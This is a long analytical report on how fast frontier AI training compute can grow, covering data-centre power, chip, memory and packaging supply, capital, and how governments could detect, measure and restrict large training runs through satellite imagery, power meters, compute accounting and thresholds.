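Google has gone furthest with its *Gemini 2.5* run across several data centres, though it did not disclose how far apart they were. Epoch AI suspects that they were in two to four neighbouring buildings and drew 20 to 200 MW in total. If so, the run is good evidence for joining nearby buildings but provides little evidence about links of 1,000 km. OpenAI and Microsoft may have done something similar. In a passage quoted in *multicluster training*, Choukse and colleagues mention jobs that fill most of a data centre, or even several data centres on the same grid.

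Google's more recent statements describe what its equipment can do. In *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, Siman-Tov and Singh (April 2026) wrote that training now needs more power and space than one data centre has. They say another Google network joins sites for very large runs, but do not name a model. Google Cloud says it can connect 134,000 of its newest TPUs in one data centre and more than a million across several sites. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* promises that speed will rise almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to a million, but Google has not announced a run of that size.

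Microsoft switched on its link between Wisconsin and Atlanta in November 2025 and said that the two sites could work on a single training job. It built them far apart because of where land and power were available. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also presents the network as a way to move different kinds of work between sites, which does not require one run to span them. Microsoft has not named a model trained across both. Epoch AI estimates that Atlanta has 636 MW of IT power and Wisconsin 369 MW. Together they have about 1,005 MW, nearly as much as New Carlisle, so a run that used every chip at both sites would draw close to a gigawatt.

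Some analysts expected this change to come sooner. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, September 2024) argued that synchronous training at a single site was reaching its limit. Two years later, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its largest run to date, at one site in Texas. Microsoft is also still expanding individual sites, and Epoch projects that the Wisconsin site alone will reach about 2,260 MW of IT power in 2028.

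## How fast training compute can grow

Microsoft's planned 2.3 GW in Wisconsin would be more than twice the IT power of any site running today. The size of a training run also depends on the efficiency of its chips, how well it uses them and how long it lasts. For a run that takes a fixed share of its site,

growth in training compute = growth in power × growth in computation per watt × growth in utilisation × growth in run length.

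If the record site's IT power doubles every ten months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/10) = 2.3 a year. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, which means it grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives 1.4, which matches Epoch AI's estimate that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch infers most sites' computing capacity from their power and an assumed chip efficiency, so the ratio partly reflects that assumption. The growth rate for computing capacity also comes from only ten record-holders. When Epoch varied the data within their likely errors, the rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, which would put the ratio between 1.0 and 2.2.

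| Factor | Recent growth per year | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 2.3 times | About 1.7 times a year until mid-2028, going by sites under construction |
| Computation per watt | 1.4 times | A similar pace for several years |
| Utilisation | No clear trend | Perhaps 2.5 times, once |
| Run length | 1.26 times | About four times, once |

Multiplying the recent rates gives growth of 2.3 × 1.4 × 1.26 = 4.1 times a year. This is close to the historical rate in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast by EPRI and Epoch AI, which reports that the training compute of frontier models has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018.

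The 40% annual improvement in computation per watt is based on nine widely used AI chips. A broader set of 47 GPUs improved by only 26% a year, and Nvidia's chips improved by about 27% a year from the H100 to the B200. Physical limits to efficiency are at least a decade away. Lower-precision arithmetic provides a further gain, but only once per format, and most frontier developers have probably already switched to 8-bit.

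Utilisation can't grow for long because it has a ceiling. Raising MFU from 20% to 40% of the 8-bit peak and effective training time from 80% to 100% would multiply useful compute by 2.5, but no run will achieve the full gain.

The limit on run length is less strict. Many recent frontier runs lasted about 100 days. EPRI cites a calculation that no run should last longer than 14 to 15 months, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would finish at the same time with a better model. In practice, competition probably keeps runs shorter than that. The longest disclosed run for a recent large model was Falcon-180B's, which took 180 days.

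### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW

EPRI and Epoch turn the formula around to forecast power. They assume that training compute keeps growing 4.2 times a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9, and divide by the growth in efficiency and run length. Efficiency improves by 33 to 52% a year in their scenarios, and runs get 10 to 20% longer. The slowest and fastest combinations at the central compute rate are

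4.2 / (1.52 × 1.20) = 2.3 and 4.2 / (1.33 × 1.10) = 2.9 times a year.

A simulation that samples all three rates at random gives a central estimate of 2.6, with 80% of results between 2.2 and 2.9. The largest run's power draw would grow from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. These figures include cooling, so 4–16 GW corresponds to about 3.3–13 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2.

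The power forecast depends heavily on the assumed length of training runs. Runs have been getting 26% longer each year, and the forecast assumes this growth will slow to about 15%, which would still double their length to 200 days by 2030. Over five years, the slowdown increases the power a run needs by nearly 60% ((1.26/1.15)^5 − 1). EPRI acknowledges that companies might accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters to compensate. In that case, the lower end of the range, which continues the historical trend in power, is the better estimate.

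The 52% for efficiency is probably too high. It assumes that 8-bit arithmetic doubles the computation per watt, but in Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 test the switch made training only 22% faster. Spread over five years, a 22% gain would raise annual efficiency growth from 33% to 38%. This correction raises the power forecast, because less efficient chips need more power for the same compute. The method does not account for whether anyone can supply that power. EPRI says it is unclear whether a 10 GW run will be feasible by 2030, even across several sites.

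GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an early test of EPRI's forecast. At EPRI's growth rates, the largest training run should have reached about 350 to 550 MW by then. The 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI has confirmed would draw about 290 MW with cooling, at a peak PUE of 1.4. All the chips at Abilene in late May would together have drawn about 570 MW. These estimates don't rule out the forecast, but a run near 290 MW would have fallen below it.

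Training compute may also have fallen behind its long-term trend. A 100-day run on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, provides 600 million H100-hours, 2.4 times as many as Grok 4 used. Grok 4 came out 14 months earlier, and on trend, training compute would have grown about fivefold in that time. To match that, OpenAI would have had to use almost the whole site or train for much longer than 100 days.

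### Sites under construction

The table lists the largest sites by planned size in Epoch AI's November 2026 data. The last column applies Epoch's default PUE so that the sizes can be compared with the EPRI forecast.

| Site | Planned IT power (MW) | Completion | Total power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2028 | 2.7 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,925 | 2028 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI, New Mexico | 1,750 | 2028 | 2.5 |
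| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 | 2028 | 2.0 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 | 2027 | 2.1 |

All five sites could support a training run of the 1 to 2 GW that EPRI expects by 2028 if the run used most of the site, but none could support a 4 GW run.

They also fall short of the trend in site power. Doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW in November 2026 would give about 3.6 GW by May 2028, around when Microsoft should finish its Wisconsin site. The 2.26 GW planned there implies doubling every 16 months, or growth of 1.7 times a year. Growth may already have slowed. The record was 237 MW in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and reaching 1,037 MW 27 months later means doubling every 12.7 months.

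Projects that Epoch doesn't count yet could fill part of the shortfall, since it includes a planned site only once construction has started. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals above 100 MW in the first half of the year, but its *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that the industry will use only 25% of the power in such proposals. Even Colossus 2, which was built exceptionally fast, took roughly 18 months to reach about 950 MW. A site that broke ground today would have to grow almost four times as quickly to reach 3.6 GW by May 2028. Existing sites could expand beyond their current plans, though Epoch considers delays more likely than early completion.

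The slowdown until mid-2028 is therefore probably real. The list is almost no help in predicting 2029 and 2030, because developers have no reason yet to start building most of the sites that will set records then.

Computing capacity should hold up better than power, since the new sites will have more efficient chips. In June, Epoch expected no site to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then projected a jump, with a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, reaching 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027 and Hyperion reaching 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch describes this as a return to trend, although the trend would give about 5 million by then, so Hyperion would be near the bottom of the expected range.

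If site power grows 1.7 times a year, computation per watt 1.4 times and run length 1.15 times, training compute grows 2.7 times a year, well below the historical 4.2. The Wisconsin site gives a similar answer. Suppose its chips deliver 2,050 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which is Abilene's figure improved by 40% a year. The site would then have about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. A 120-day run on all of them, at an MFU of 20% against the 8-bit peak and an effective training time of 80%, would perform

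4.6 × 10^6 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.04 × 10^7 s ≈ 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

That is 30 times the compute of Grok 4 a little over three years later, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. A developer could increase compute faster by linking several sites, but this would make the run more complicated.

### Wafers, memory and packaging

An AI chip combines parts from several factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, prints the processors on silicon wafers. Memory makers such as SK Hynix stack layers of ordinary memory, called DRAM, into high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant then mounts processors and memory side by side on a common base. TSMC calls its version of this step CoWoS.

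Wafers made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process are in the shortest supply in 2026, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving their chips to this process at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, estimate that AI will take just under 60% of the process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expect a shortage for two years because TSMC has to build more factory space before it can install more machines.

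Smartphone chips are the main source of manufacturing capacity that could be moved to AI. If TSMC moved a quarter of its 3-nanometre smartphone wafers (109,000 wafers) to AI, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. At the 55,000 wafers per gigawatt that SemiAnalysis uses elsewhere, that would be enough for about 2 GW of data centres.

Extra processors are useless without memory, which was also short in March 2026. Storing a given amount of data in high-bandwidth memory takes three times as much wafer area as in ordinary DRAM, and the next generation will take nearly four times as much. Nvidia also raised the amount of high-bandwidth memory per GPU by 50% from Blackwell to Rubin and plans to roughly quadruple it for Rubin Ultra. Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that memory makers can earn as much from it as from high-bandwidth memory, so AI companies will probably have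 to pay more when they renegotiate contracts for 2027.

A 25% fall in consumer electronics shipments would free DRAM equal to almost 80% of 2026 demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But the same wafers would yield only about a third as much HBM, because HBM needs more wafer area for the same capacity.

Sources disagree about whether the shortage of packaging capacity is easing. Chiam and colleagues thought in March that it was. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reports that TSMC's chief executive called capacity "extremely tight" in July. Capacity is growing fast. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), relaying the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, puts it at just over 30,000 wafers a month in 2024, 70,000 in 2025 and more than 130,000 by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price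 increase* cites a lower estimate of 106,000 for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. It also reports that packaging equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive and that Rubin chips may take seven times as long to test as chips of the H100's generation.

Demand will use almost all of this capacity. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports a DIGITIMES forecast that TSMC's customers will need an average of 180,000 packaging wafers a month in 2027. If monthly capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 227,000 wafers over the year, it will average about 179,000. Other companies can package some chips, so a packaging shortfall is easier to fix than a shortfall in 3-nanometre wafers.

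Later in the decade, the limit may move to the machines that print the chips. In March, SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, calculated how many gigawatts they could support. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced chips require. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 2 million passes of a wafer through such a machine. One machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which makes

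75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year,

so each gigawatt a year takes about 3.5 machines. Patel expects ASML's output to rise from 70 a year to about 100, for a total of 700 machines in use by 2030. If all of them made AI chips, they could supply 200 GW a year.

Phones and computers will take some of that capacity, while faster machines and more efficient chips will get more out of it. Patel leaves out both improvements, so the limit on computation is higher than the limit in gigawatts suggests. He put deployment in 2026 at 20 to 30 GW. That would reach 200 GW in two and a half to three years if it grew 2.3 times a year, or in about four years if it grew 1.7 times a year.

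### Capital and the competing demand from users

Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt at roughly $50 billion. EPRI's 2025 figures imply about $37 billion, and the difference probably reflects newer chips and more expensive memory. At Patel's price, the Wisconsin site would cost about $113 billion, and a site for a 16 GW run would cost about $670 billion. SemiAnalysis forecast that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would together invest $600 billion in 2026.

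A training run costs much less than the site. If the chips last five years, a 100-day run uses up about 5% of the hardware's life, at a cost of $2.7 billion per gigawatt. A developer therefore needs to find the money for the whole site in advance and a profitable use for it after the run.

A lack of money has not yet stopped the largest builders. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that investment by the four companies and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings. In August it concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Companies could spend more than their operating cash flow for a few years without financing becoming that obstacle. EPRI points out that the cost of the largest clusters has roughly doubled every year. At that rate it would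 rise about a thousandfold in a decade, and EPRI expects growth in compute to slow "almost certainly by the 2030s".

Serving users also competes with training for the same chips. In March, Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each had 2 to 2.5 GW. If Anthropic's annual revenue grew by $60 billion over the following ten months, the company would need about $40 billion a year of extra computing to serve its customers. Renting a gigawatt costs $10 billion a year, so Anthropic would need another 4 GW before any increase in training. Patel expected each company to have 5 to 6 GW or slightly more by the end of 2026.

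The industry uses an average of a third of its power for training, according to Epoch AI. At that share, a company with 5.5 GW would have about 1.8 GW to spread over several models and sites. It can concentrate more on one run for a few months and serve users with older chips. But it can't stop serving them, so strong demand for AI may limit the largest run even while revenue from it funds new sites.

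### How the 2024 forecast has fared

The best-known study of these limits is *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Epoch AI published in 2024. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. In its projections, power became the limit first, followed by chips. Training data and delays inside the cluster looked less restrictive, although the lowest estimate for data allowed only 6 × 10^28 FLOP.

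| Quantity | 2024 estimate for 2030 | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Power for AI data centres in the US | 30 GW | 15 to 21 GW at the end of 2025 |
| Largest single campus | 2 to 5 GW | 1.0 GW of IT power, with 2.3 GW planned for 2028 |
| Chips available for training | 100 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold for all uses through 2025 |
| Share of US AI power one run could use | 26% | At most 4% for GPT-6 Astra |

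The first row is based on the assumption that the US has 50% to 70% of the 30 GW that Epoch counted worldwide. If so, the US reached at least half of the 2030 figure in less than two years. Patel expected it to add another 20 GW in 2026, so it has probably passed 30 GW already. EPRI's 2025 report went out of date even faster. It assumed 10 GW worldwide, but Epoch's estimate for the end of that year was three times as high.

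The estimate for chips also looks cautious. If one run could use a quarter of the world's AI chips, the total would have to reach 400 million H100-equivalents by 2030, 20 times the number sold through 2025. The total would need to grow by a factor of 1.8 a year. It has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarises Epoch's data.

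The study overestimated how concentrated computing capacity would be. It assumed that the leading company would have a third of US capacity and could put 80% of that share into one run, but companies have spread their chips over many sites and uses. The 2 × 10^29 FLOP run is still possible, but if training compute grows 2.7 times a year after a full-site run in Wisconsin in 2028, it will reach only about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

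### Which limit comes first, and the cost of a delay

Chips are the most likely limit on the growth of training compute until late 2027. The largest sites already have more power than any known training run has used, while companies don't have enough wafers and memory to cover both training and serving. Patel, unlike Jensen Huang, sees power as a 2025 bottleneck that the industry can solve. He reasons that data centres take about a year to build, while chip factories take two to three.

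In late 2027 and 2028, power at single sites could become the tighter limit again. DIGITIMES expects manufacturers to ship 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027. At about 2 kilowatts each, they would need around 50 GW, roughly twice what Patel expected the industry to deploy in 2026. If the chips ship as expected but power projects are delayed, some chips will sit unused until there is electricity to run them. A training run that needs a whole site will also have to wait for one of the few that are large enough.

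Patel expects lithography to limit the industry as a whole by 2029 or 2030. It would not necessarily limit the largest training run, because even 13 GW of IT power is only 7% of his figure of 200 GW a year. Capital and the difficulty of assembling so much power are more serious obstacles to a run of that size.

A one-year slip in power would delay training compute by less than a year, because chips keep improving in the meantime. If site power stops growing for a year and then resumes its old pace, each level of compute arrives late by

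delay = 1 year × ln(growth in power) / ln(growth in training compute).

With the recent rates of 2.3 and 4.1, the delay is about seven months. With the slower rates of 1.7 and 2.7, it is about six months. This assumes that the operator fills the late site with newer chips. If the operator has already bought the chips and can't use them elsewhere, it loses the full year.

A developer could also make up for the missing power by training for longer. At the recent growth rate, a one-year delay would leave a site with 1/2.3 of the planned power, so a 100-day run would take 230 days. The model would be finished a little over four months late, and the run would still be well under the 14-month limit.

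## What governments can observe, measure and restrict

Frontier training needs large sites, a lot of electricity and chips from a few factories, and governments have some control over all three. Governments can find out how much computing a site could do far more easily than they can find out what it is actually doing. Most of the rules that now affect gigawatt sites protect the grid and the customers who pay for it. Few deal with the risks of AI, and most of the stricter measures aimed at those risks are still proposals.

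### Finding a gigawatt site

Anyone can buy satellite images, so an observer can look for data centres without permission from their owners or host countries. Epoch AI looks for a combination of features that warehouses and factories lack: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Free low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs.

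These features are hard to hide at a gigawatt site, because its cooling equipment is large and has to be outdoors. Construction also involves thousands of workers. The 875-acre Abilene site had around 3,000 in July 2025, and Epoch AI notes that it is hard to vet so many people from so many organisations.

Permits provide some details that images miss. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so US data centres normally need an air-quality permit, which gives the number and size of the generators. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak power, although at the largest sites it is increasingly likely to be much lower. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power per building, based on company reports, cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

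Governments can also use images to assess sites in other countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Huawei's chips are less efficient, so the site needs about 2.6 times as much power as Abilene for the same computing capacity. This makes Chinese sites easier to find than American ones of equal capacity.

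On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%, compared with 44% in September. The missing capacity includes many sites below 100 MW, and some standard Amazon buildings are hard to assess because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. A government could probably do better than a nonprofit, since it can demand records and has its own satellites.

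### Why a 10 MW site blends in

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 MW, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. Its main evidence is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. One small test is weak evidence for a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres.

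The limit makes physical sense because cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, and few ordinary buildings of that size have cooling towers.

Recognising a data centre, even one of 10 MW, does not show that it contains AI chips. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size, and the true number is probably higher. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with an average capacity of 75 MW.

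A utility can see from its electricity records which customers draw a lot of power day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories do so as well as AI data centres. The records belong to utilities, so a foreign government cannot inspect them without cooperation. A gigawatt customer still stands out, because few loads are that large.

Sales records also narrow the search. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unexplained. That is as many as the largest known sites contain, so sales records alone could not rule out a hidden cluster of that size. Images almost certainly could rule one out, because a million chips in one place would need about a gigawatt of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hidden sites with 10,000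 to 100,000 H100-equivalents remain possible.

### Detecting training from a power meter

A site's power draw can help show whether its chips are training a model. The chips in a synchronous training run all pause to exchange gradients at about the same time, so the site's power draw dips repeatedly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for this pattern with a meter that is on the site's supply but outside the operator's control.

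The study simulated power draw because it had no measurements from a large site. In its model, a training run repeats its cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. The run computes for 55 to 80% of each cycle, and its power draw falls by about 30% while it exchanges data. Power draw also fluctuates during inference, but irregularly, because the servers constantly add and remove users' requests.

The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the detector has to follow it. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping segments of 16 seconds and measures how strongly power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then chooses one frequency in each segment to get the highest possible score:

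score = [sum of ln(strength at the chosen frequency / median strength) − steps moved] / number of segments.

A step is 1/16 Hz, so the formula penalises a path that jumps between frequencies. The detector reports training if the score is above about 0.91. A rhythm that stays at one frequency reaches this score if it is about 2.5 times (e^0.91) as strong as the median. In one example, inference scored 0.73.

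Kimpson and colleagues set the detection threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would trigger a false alarm. Their detector caught every training run whose rhythm typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of runs at the largest drift they tried, 1.5 Hz. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% at 0.4 Hz.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to 32%, because each reading covered roughly a whole cycle and averaged out the swing. Hourly electricity records are therefore too coarse to show it.

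A false-alarm rate of 1% per recording would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, since a day has 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this by combining each day's results, and only 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent sites then set off an alarm. They also tested deliberate concealment and found it mostly ineffective or costly to the operator.

The detector picks up a regular load, but training is only one possible cause. Large batches of inference can repeat in a similar way, as can programs unrelated to AI. A single A100's own power management produced a rhythm between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz. Inspectors could keep a list of such signals for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. Inspectors also can't use the meter to distinguish a permitted small run from a forbidden large one.

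The simulated data are a more basic weakness. The training model is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real sites. The detector's frequency range may also be too high for the largest runs. Meta's training steps took about 20 seconds on 98,000 GPUs, which corresponds to 0.05 Hz. The detector might still identify such a run from faster variations within each step, but otherwise it would need longer segments and a new test.

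Batteries that smooth a site's power for the grid would also weaken the signal, so the meter would have to be placed between the batteries and the chips. Sensors closer to the chips have stronger experimental support. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy using a probe on a real GPU's power cables, but fitting such probes would require far more access to a site.

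Using either kind of sensor for oversight would require a law or agreement that lets inspectors install it. In its alert, NERC already tells grid planners to ask whether a site will do AI training, but only so that they can study its effect on the grid.

### Checking how companies use known chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips as well as buildings, because many small sites can work together and the chip supply chain has few companies to monitor. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Future chips could also report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world.

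The next task would be to show that a site has not trained a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of everything its chips do and inspectors check the register by repeating some of the work. The operator passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few to train a forbidden model.

A site that runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days uses 240 million chip-hours. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, each chip-hour performs 1.4 × 10^18 operations, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 70 million chip-hours. To rule out a run of that size, the operator has to account for at least 170 million chip-hours, or 71% of the total. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, it has to account for 97%. Inspectors also have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across sites, since ten sites with 7 million each could together have completed a 10^26 FLOP run.

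Repeating the work is hard because it needs a data centre that both sides trust with commercial and military secrets. It also works best on runs that inspectors can repeat exactly, which they often cannot do with fault-tolerant runs.

Scher and Thiergart argue that most of these technical methods need years of development, but that physical access can often replace them. They add that interviews and whistleblower protection would help to check many kinds of promises. If inspectors could not settle a doubt, cutting the power would still be a crude remedy. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an authority can do this at each facility once all the chips are in known facilities.

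### What a compute threshold does

The EU AI Act uses training compute to help decide which general-purpose models need closer attention. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also put a model in this category on other grounds. In either case, developers have to evaluate the model and reduce any risks they find.

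A large site passes this threshold very quickly. Take one with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which is between Colossus 2's present size of 1.1 million and the 1.8 million that Epoch AI projects for early 2027. If its chips run at 40% of their 16-bit peak, it reaches 10^25 FLOP in

10^25 / (1.4 × 10^6 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 18,000 seconds, or 5 hours.

At 40% of the 8-bit peak, it would take only two and a half hours. The table uses the 16-bit figure and ignores interruptions.

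| Training compute (FLOP) | Site with 1.4 million H100-equivalents | Site with 10,000 H100-equivalents | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 30 minutes | 3 days | A proposed international ban |
| 10^25 | 5 hours | 29 days | EU AI Act |
| 10^26 | 2 days | 10 months | California's SB 53 |
| 10^27 | 3 weeks | 8 years | Two other proposed bans |

Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the EU threshold or learning that it will. The developer does not have to stop training when it passes the threshold. If the site in the example ran for another two weeks, it would reach about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Grok 4 used.

 

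The notice should normally come earlier than that. Large runs take months to plan, so a developer usually knows in advance that it will cross the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the duty to notify already applies at the planning stage.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the classification is for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The compute threshold no longer identifies such models well, since Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute in 2025. The Commission has to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary.

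California's SB 53 applies to training runs above 10^26 FLOP. According to Rahman, it requires transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million, which is less than the cost of renting a gigawatt of computing for an hour. A federal order required developers to report runs above the same threshold from October 2023 until January 2025.

A ban would slow training, whereas a reporting duty does not. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an international ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, with registration of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would also limit a cluster's computing speed. The looser limit is 10^20 FLOP/s, the peak 8-bit speed of about 50,000 H100s. At 20% of that peak, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take 19 months.

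### Electricity and chips as points of control

Grid regulators have the most direct means of slowing a site, because they can delay its connection to the grid, as Texas has done, or attach conditions to that connection. Requiring a site to cut its power use during shortages has much less effect. If a site had to stop for 88 hours a year, a training run would lose 1% of its time, plus the time taken by a few restarts.

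These powers apply to how much electricity a site uses, regardless of what its chips are computing. Regulators are responsible for keeping the grid reliable and charges fair, so they would probably need new legislation to refuse a site power because a model might be dangerous.

Electricity also gives governments little control over AI training in other countries. Epoch AI calculates that 30 GW of AI data centres would take about 90% of Britain's average power generation but only 2.5% of China's. China is short of chips rather than power, and the US can restrict its access to them through export controls. These controls are practical partly because the supply chain depends on TSMC, ASML and just three makers of high-bandwidth memory.

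The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would equal almost three sites the size of Colossus 2.

Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its lead in computing per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these give Nvidia a lead in total computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028, so the controls should keep much of their effect through at least 2028.

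Export controls limit how many chips a country has but don't show how it uses them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US needs a "know your customer" scheme, in which sellers and cloud companies check who their customers are.

| Measure | Who decides | Status | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas connection and curtailment rules | State commission and ERCOT | In force, large connections paused in August | Protecting the grid and other customers |
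| NERC standards for large loads | FERC | Awaiting approval | Grid reliability |
| Air permits for generators | Environmental regulators | In force | Air quality |
| Chip export controls | US government | In force | Limiting rivals' computing capacity |
| EU AI Act threshold | European Commission | In force | Identifying risky models |
| SB 53 threshold | California | In force | Transparency about risky models |
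| Power meters, compute accounting and training bans | Parties to a future agreement | Proposed | Preventing dangerous training |

### How far these controls reach

A data centre's capacity does not show how it is used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing capacity probably does not go to frontier AI, so counting data centres reveals little about who is training what. Capacity does limit how much training a site can do. In 100 days at 40% of its 16-bit peak, the Horinger site could perform about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly half the compute used to train Grok 4. Cloud companies also know who rents their chips, and governments could require them to report large customers.

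On-site power lets a company avoid the queue for a grid connection and some of the conditions that come with it. Governments still have some oversight, because gas turbines need air permits and are visible from above. But enforcement can be inconsistent. Epoch AI reports that xAI put turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, and that it may have installed some turbines before it had permits.

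Splitting a training run among several sites makes it harder to attribute, but large sites remain visible. An observer can see Microsoft's data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta without knowing whether they are training one model or two. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, Heim and Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing capacity for a frontier model. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers could share information about customers who split up their workloads.

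Heim and Pilz also expect that building the fibre links would reveal a training run split across sites. Google's test over links of 2 to 5 Gbps weakens that argument, and it is weaker still for reinforcement learning. The argument from ownership is stronger, since a company has to buy the chips wherever it puts them. Rahman finds that a developer could evade existing and proposed thresholds by combining small sites, at extra cost, and recommends chip tracking, financial investigation, whistleblowing and registration rules that count memory as well as speed.

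Efficiency gains are the hardest problem for any control that depends on size. Suppose that each year better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability and chips do 40% more computing per watt. The power needed then falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, and a model that takes a gigawatt to train today would take 10 MW after about four and a half years.

The largest runs would still need large sites, because developers use efficiency gains to train better models as well as to match existing ones with less compute. Governments could therefore still monitor frontier training from outside while failing to detect smaller runs that reproduce older abilities. Chip tracking would be less affected than satellite images, since it follows each new chip from the factory whatever the size of the site. It would be much less effective for chips sold before tracking began.
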